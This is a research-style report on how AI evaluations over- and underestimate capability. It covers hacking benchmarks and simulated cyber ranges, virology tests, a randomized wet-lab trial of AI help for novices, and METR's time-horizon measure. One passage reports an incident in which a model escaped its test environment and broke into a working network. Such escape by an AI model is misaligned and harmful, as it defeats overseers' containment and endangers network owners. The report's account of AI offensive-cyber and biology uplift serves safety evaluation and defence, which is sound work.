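The second contest had 62 puzzles and more than 8,000 teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five. About two-thirds of the puzzles required connecting to another machine, which the agent's set-up could not handle well. CAI solved 20 and finished 859th, roughly the top 10%. But *CAI* (2025), written by that agent's developers, reports that the agent was in 22nd place after three hours, when they switched it off. Someone who saw only the final rankings would have underestimated both agents.

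Open contests show only what the teams that enter can do. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted. Developers can also look for this problem by trying more than one set-up. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ran 50 puzzles with both its own set-up and one from the company that wrote the puzzles, before judging that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough.

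### How long the first human team took

The benchmark *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) can be used to check whether a puzzle's difficulty for humans predicts whether models solve it. It contains 40 professional-level puzzles and records how long the first human team took to solve each one in the original contest. These first solve times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They measure how people actually performed, whereas contest organizers usually assign points for difficulty before anyone has tried the puzzles.

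Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time was a strong indicator of difficulty for AI agents. Without hints, models solved 73% of the puzzles that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and none that had taken longer.

The sharp cutoff may partly reflect the test's limits. Agents had 15 steps and could see only the last three, along with the original instructions. These limits matter most for puzzles that need a lot of work. When the researchers divided the puzzles into smaller questions, GPT-4o solved one with a first solve time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken people just over two hours when it was given the smaller questions, three attempts and a different way of entering commands. That way of entering commands made GPT-4o perform worse, so a set-up that helps one model may not suit another.

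Claude Mythos later became the first model to complete every Cybench puzzle, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. First solve time ranked the puzzles well for 2024 models, but the 11-minute cutoff did not predict what later models could do.

Difficulty labels have been less reliable on some newer tests. The security company Irregular asks models to attack real software and hardware that contain no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, "elite", so the labels did identify the hardest ones.

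### Simulated attacks and computing budgets

Real attacks usually take many more steps than a puzzle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. This improvement required no special skill from the person running the model.

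Smaller budgets used to be reasonable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models often got stuck, so letting them continue mostly cost more money. This began to change with models released around November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many attempts.

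A fixed budget is most misleading on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If every task has the same token limit, agents run out on the longest tasks first, and those tasks look too hard for them. Human time can therefore help evaluators set token budgets, even when it is a poor guide to what a model cannot do. There is a lot of variation around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering. Extra tokens help less when a model cannot check its own work.

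No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so a rule-out argument based on the first result would have been out of date within weeks.

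AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

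### Novices with chatbots and with agents

People have also failed at hacking tasks because they had the wrong kind of AI system. The research organization RAND gave participants hacking puzzles, chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources alone. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant. Both novices and people with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder puzzles.

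RAND then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

This is probably right, but the researchers ran the second test themselves, so it does not show how often real novices would succeed. One model also used progress that another had left on a target system, which saved it time and money. The comparison changes both the model and the way it is used, so it cannot show which mattered more.

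The consulting firm Booz Allen tested the same model with and without supporting software. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points at breaking into a network and came 15th of 18 models, while Claude Mythos came first with 80. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task, the model rivaled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells a product for stopping AI attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its finding is consistent with what Google and Palisade found in 2024.

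### Networks without defenders

Even an accurate score can overstate the danger outside a test. A puzzle always contains a flaw, and the player knows it. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look in a large system. In Booz Allen's tests, nearly every model did very well at finding a planted flaw, but all nine that it tested on a real flaw in a large software library scored zero. (Its report also says that Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it, and does not explain the contradiction.)

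Simulated networks also lack people trying to stop the attack. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders, gave the model access to the network at the start, and didn't penalize it for doing things that would set off alarms. A real company might notice and shut the attacker out. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. AISI and RAND want tests with active defenders, but these cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

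Zero Energy only partly meets this objection. Its security was stronger, but nobody was watching the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that someone using the public version could break into a well-defended company.

However, some attacks have succeeded outside simulations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into a working network. The following month, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

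Tests can therefore understate what a model can do on a task and overstate how dangerous success would be elsewhere. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out.

### Limited effort and difficulty intuitions

Most of the measured error in the 2024 tests came from limited elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo went from almost zero to a perfect score on the buffer overflow tests, and GPT-4o went from solving 26 InterCode puzzles to solving 79, without any change in the model or the puzzles. Human intuitions about difficulty did not directly cause the initial low scores.

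Intuitions about difficulty may still have made the scores easier to believe. Bhatt and colleagues note that exploiting software flaws typically requires skilled people, so a model's failure would not have surprised many readers. InterCode's puzzles are for high-school students, so failing most of them can be mistaken for strong evidence of general weakness. Either belief could have discouraged evaluators from looking for faults in the set-up, but none of these studies measured how much these beliefs mattered.

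Evaluators also had practical reasons for their limits. Meta wanted a test that did not depend on how a particular system worked. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks so that it can compare models over time, and says the limit understates what the models can do.

Misjudged difficulty was more clearly a factor in Palisade's first contest and in Zero Energy, where the organizers expected their tests to be harder for AI than they were. But Palisade had based its estimate on an AI agent's earlier results, so measuring how hard a task is for AI does not prevent this mistake if agents then improve.

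AISI tests whether a small budget explains a model's failure by raising the budget and checking whether the model can solve harder tasks. If results stop improving, the failure is better evidence of the model's limits, but only with that set-up. Glazunov and Brand expected scores on the buffer overflow tests to level off at around 0.50 under Meta's original prompt, however many attempts a model had. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 in ten attempts.

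## Virology questions and laboratory work

An AI agent can carry out much of a hacking attack by itself, but laboratory work still needs a person's hands. Experts on biological risk have both underestimated and overestimated what AI adds to that work. In one survey, most respondents expected that models would not match top virologists on a written test about laboratory problems until after 2030, but a model did so within months. In a later survey, respondents expected AI to help beginners a great deal in a real laboratory, but a trial found no clear effect on how many finished.

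### Tacit knowledge

People who doubt that a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus usually point to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. An experienced biologist may notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, or suspect the cause of a failed experiment, without being able to explain how. Language models learn mainly from text, so they seemed likely to lack this skill and be unable to pass it on to a beginner.

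Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but mostly haven't, some is muscle memory, and some exists only in the shared habits of a team. A model can learn expert judgement if enough of it has been published, but reading the model's advice does not give anyone muscle memory.

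Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, whereas learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. US colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. But those graduates had teachers, and Jia and colleagues based their time estimates on their own laboratory experience, so finding out how well people can learn alone requires an experiment.

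### A written test for virologists

In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 expert-written questions, some with images, about problems that come up in virology experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

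Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this test and others like it, with 4 to 10 statements per question. If a question has five statements and the judgements are independent, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and the model's 43.8% corresponds to about 85%. The model was clearly ahead, but by less than the doubled score suggests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague or run another experiment, so their low average doesn't mean that virologists can solve only a fifth of their own laboratory problems.

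o3's score shows that models had learned a good deal of practical knowledge that people had expected them to lack. A written question can cover only what an expert managed to put into words, though, so the score is no evidence about the other kinds of tacit knowledge.

### What experts expected from the test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

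The same experts also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. Taken literally, these answers meant that the risk was already five times as high as the experts had thought.

Another answer in the survey casts doubt on that reading. The median expert put the risk at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The ability to make a virus is surely more dangerous than the ability to answer questions about one, yet the experts attached slightly more risk to the test score. With 46 experts, the order of the two medians could easily be due to chance, but they should have been further apart. Human projection could explain this. Virologists who do well on such a test can usually do the lab work too, so an expert who imagines an AI with a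 top score may also imagine one that can guide people through that work. This is only a guess, because the forecasts don't show how the experts reasoned.

The experts thought safeguards would help. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around model restrictions and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

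### Beginners in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI helps people do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

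Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks. The three core tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

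During the trial, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts of how many participants would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
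|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected 30% of them to finish with the internet alone, over four times the actual share, and thought AI would raise that by only a third. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group but expected AI to double the success rate. Years of practice may make laboratory work look easier than it is for beginners. Parry and colleagues point out that the gap between the groups of forecasters is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

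The researchers had also been too optimistic. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it.

### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The trial did not refute the median forecasts, which imply that AI roughly doubles those chances (a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25).

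It did refute the idea that AI would get a large share of beginners through the work. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. (Both figures assume that one participant's success does not affect another's.)

A trial would have to be much bigger to reliably detect a doubling. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" here mostly means that too few people finished to tell whether the groups differed.

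Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not require participants to combine them into one project. The nine successes therefore also do not show that nine beginners could have made a virus on their own.

### Signs that AI helped

Far more people succeeded at individual tasks, so small effects are easier to detect there. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, including those for a warm-up and an extension task.

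| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy than one between the full groups, because having AI may have affected who kept coming.

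Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on a whole series of steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The best reading is probably that AI gave a modest benefit.

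Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. They had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce virus, so if success at the other two core tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%. The same few people tended to succeed at both tasks, and those people matter more than the average participant when the concern is a rare and serious harm.

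Tacit knowledge does not explain the pattern very well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. More than half of the beginners who had only the internet managed it, and AI may have helped most on this task. The task where AI did not help was assembling DNA, part of which is done on a computer.

### The same models at a computer

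AI made a large difference on purely computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold.

| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts, internet only |
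|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, and scored lower than them on the fourth, in molecular biology. Only ten people took the written tests, and their backgrounds were in subjects such as English and philosophy. A separate group of 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks. AI made no significant difference on one long virology task, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

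People in both this study and the laboratory trial used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain why this study found so much more benefit. The tasks, however, were different. A test question presents a problem that an expert has already noticed and described in technical terms, and answering it only requires ticking the right boxes. In the laboratory, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognize bad advice and then carry out the good advice by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason benchmarks overstate what AI does for beginners.

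A virologist who scored 27.7% would have learned the answers over years of laboratory work and could probably do that work too. A philosophy graduate with a chatbot can get the same score with no laboratory experience. An evaluator who treated the two scores alike would overestimate the graduate's laboratory skills, just as people can overestimate a model's other skills from its score on hard mathematics problems.

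The beginners also got less from the models than they could have. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, while o3 alone had scored 43.8%. Most tried to verify the models' answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task conveys what a written description leaves out. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

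### Wrong advice about DNA

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see why AI had not helped participants assemble DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many participants had failed before the hands-on part began. Early in the task, they had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer.

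The original analysis made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempts, 27 people in the group were using the wrong pieces and another four were using the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

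So part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a mistake in choosing materials, and 2025 models often gave wrong advice about that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded prompts better. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the group would have completed the task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who did choose correctly may also have been better at the rest of the task.

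Wrong advice from the AI explains its lack of benefit on this task better than it explains the task's difficulty, since only 18% of the internet group succeeded. Still, if bad advice caused the trial's result, the next good model should change it, whereas someone who blamed tacit knowledge alone would expect the result to hold for years.

### Later evidence

The UK AI Security Institute had already reported more worrying results in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also said that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. That claim is consistent with Active Site's trial, where some beginners succeeded with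 AI and about as many succeeded without it. Measuring uplift requires knowing how many beginners would have succeeded without AI.

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It also reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert on several computer-based biology tasks.

Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given everything the scientists had known at the time and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

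These scores are a little harsh, because the criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable experiment, and because the researchers reworked tasks that a model had passed trivially. None of the tasks was about making viruses. The effect of the hints matters more, because a trained biologist could often supply such a hint and a beginner could not.

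Some benchmark designers are trying to get closer to daily laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. Using raw data should make the questions more realistic, but a model can still answer them without anyone doing the experiment.

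### Evidence for release decisions

When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks about laboratory work, developers could argue that the models could not replace an expert's help. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so that argument no longer holds. In an essay for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough and that developers need trials with real people.

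A high score does not establish the danger. The 2025 trial is good evidence against that inference, at least for beginners and the models of that year. If a benchmark's questions really are easier than the dangerous work, it can be reassuring when models score below experts. When models score above experts, the result is mostly a reason for the developer to investigate further.

Trials are slow, however. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year to set up, and the companies released four new leading models while it was running. A developer usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, but according to METR's essay, skilled staff are scarcer than money. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and relying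 on benchmarks for the models released in between.

This works only if a developer can correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a bad trial result, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The safeguards also have to exist by the time the result arrives. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions.

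Companies have also run smaller trials. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's tests with beginners contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, and that earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. Grading written plans on a scale gives more information about each participant than counting who finishes a laboratory task, but someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

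Another approach is to compare a new model with those already available. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that a programming model from Meta does no better than similarly capable open models on two sets of biology questions. This comparison doesn't require judging how hard the questions are for people. The result supports the claim that the new model adds little risk, but not that the existing models are safe.

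Forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after seeing the trial. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% without.

The forecasters also expected little from newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of an AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had overestimated AI before, but these forecasts may be too low, because they were made before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models no longer make.

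### Whether beginners are the people to worry about

Some critics think that trials with beginners test the wrong threat. People with some training know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from better models sooner than beginners do. By the time AI can guide a complete beginner through the work, it may have been helping trained people with their particular difficulties for years. A safety rule triggered only when beginners succeed would then take effect too late.

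Two past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefense researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do. Hong and colleagues did not find that prior biology experience changed AI's effect in their trial, but they could test this only for the task of growing cells, and all their participants were close to beginners.

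Others answer that beginners are far more numerous. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause a mass-casualty attack. Among 300 million Americans, that makes 300 people, but among 200,000 people with a doctorate in biology, it makes only 0.2. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a would-be attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That could well be true while beginners almost always fail, but not if AI enabled even a few percent of them to succeed. The calculation also leaves out most people with useful training, who fall somewhere between the two groups.

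The trial may have understated the danger from beginners because its participants were students earning an hourly wage, could not ask anyone for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. An average over 77 students does not test that claim directly. On the other hand, the participants were given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

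Trials with experts would be harder to run than trials with beginners. Beginners are roughly interchangeable, but one expert may have three years of experience and another twenty, so a fair comparison needs more people or has to test each person both with and without AI. METR's essay adds that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when a team is trying to make something new than when it follows an established method. It recommends starting pilot studies now, because working out how to run expert trials will take several attempts.

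## Measuring difficulty instead of guessing it

The virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial showed that people with experience of a task can still misjudge its difficulty. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure difficulty by timing how long people take, by inferring it from models' results, or by scoring each task against written scales. All of these methods still depend on human judgement at some point.

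### Timing experts

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a model could do in practice.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n numbers). If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's human time is 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70, because the 120-minute attempt affects it more.

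AI agents then attempt each task, usually six times, and a program grades the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also check whether an agent cheated or had too few tokens to finish. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number α is higher for more able models, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

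Suppose a model has α = 3 and β = 0.5. Its horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 27% |
| 17 hours | 12% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 9 minutes. Someone who gave this model one-hour jobs because they heard it had a one-hour horizon would see it fail half the time.

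### The latest horizons

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | about a working week |

The two Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from press reports of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a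 year. The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues originally found would multiply them by a little over three.

METR warns against misreading these numbers. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who knew the code might need much less. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear right answer, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

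For its November update, METR tested models on some less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How good the human times are

Long tasks are expensive to time. When METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the other 26 (METR, 2026). These long tasks matter most for the strongest models, but their measured difficulty is still largely an expert's guess. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR marked every figure above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

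*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ in speed, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than it looks from the successful times alone. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, and their growth rate stays the same.

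The trend would be wrong if the error changed with task length. For instance, METR might have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

A factor of 2.3 makes little difference to a plot of seven years of progress, but it matters more when an evaluator has to decide whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold.

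The writer Ramez Naam objects more basically that the horizons are far too long for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the two companies. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those horizons directly. Naam converted them from a different index of AI capability, which adds some error, but surely not enough to explain gaps this large.

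Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, which could account for more of the gap. Naam discusses this objection in a reply to critics. If a fifth of the requests at every task length were impossible, a perfect model would never get above 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Still, Naam's result points in the same direction as METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

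### The calculator objection

A calculator has no meaningful time horizon. It can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person several minutes, but it cannot name the animal in a photograph, which takes a person a second. Its success depends on whether the task is arithmetic, not on how long the task takes a person. Researchers could still fit METR's curve to a calculator's results, but the resulting time horizon would depend on how many arithmetic problems were in the test.

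A time horizon makes sense only if a model's chance of success falls steadily as human time rises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) makes this assumption explicit and checks it on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The assumption holds well over the whole range, so language models doing software tasks differ from calculators in this respect.

Human completion time barely predicts difficulty for AI on tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, which gave better predictions on tasks not used in the fitting. The curve was almost flat in that range, so a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than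 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

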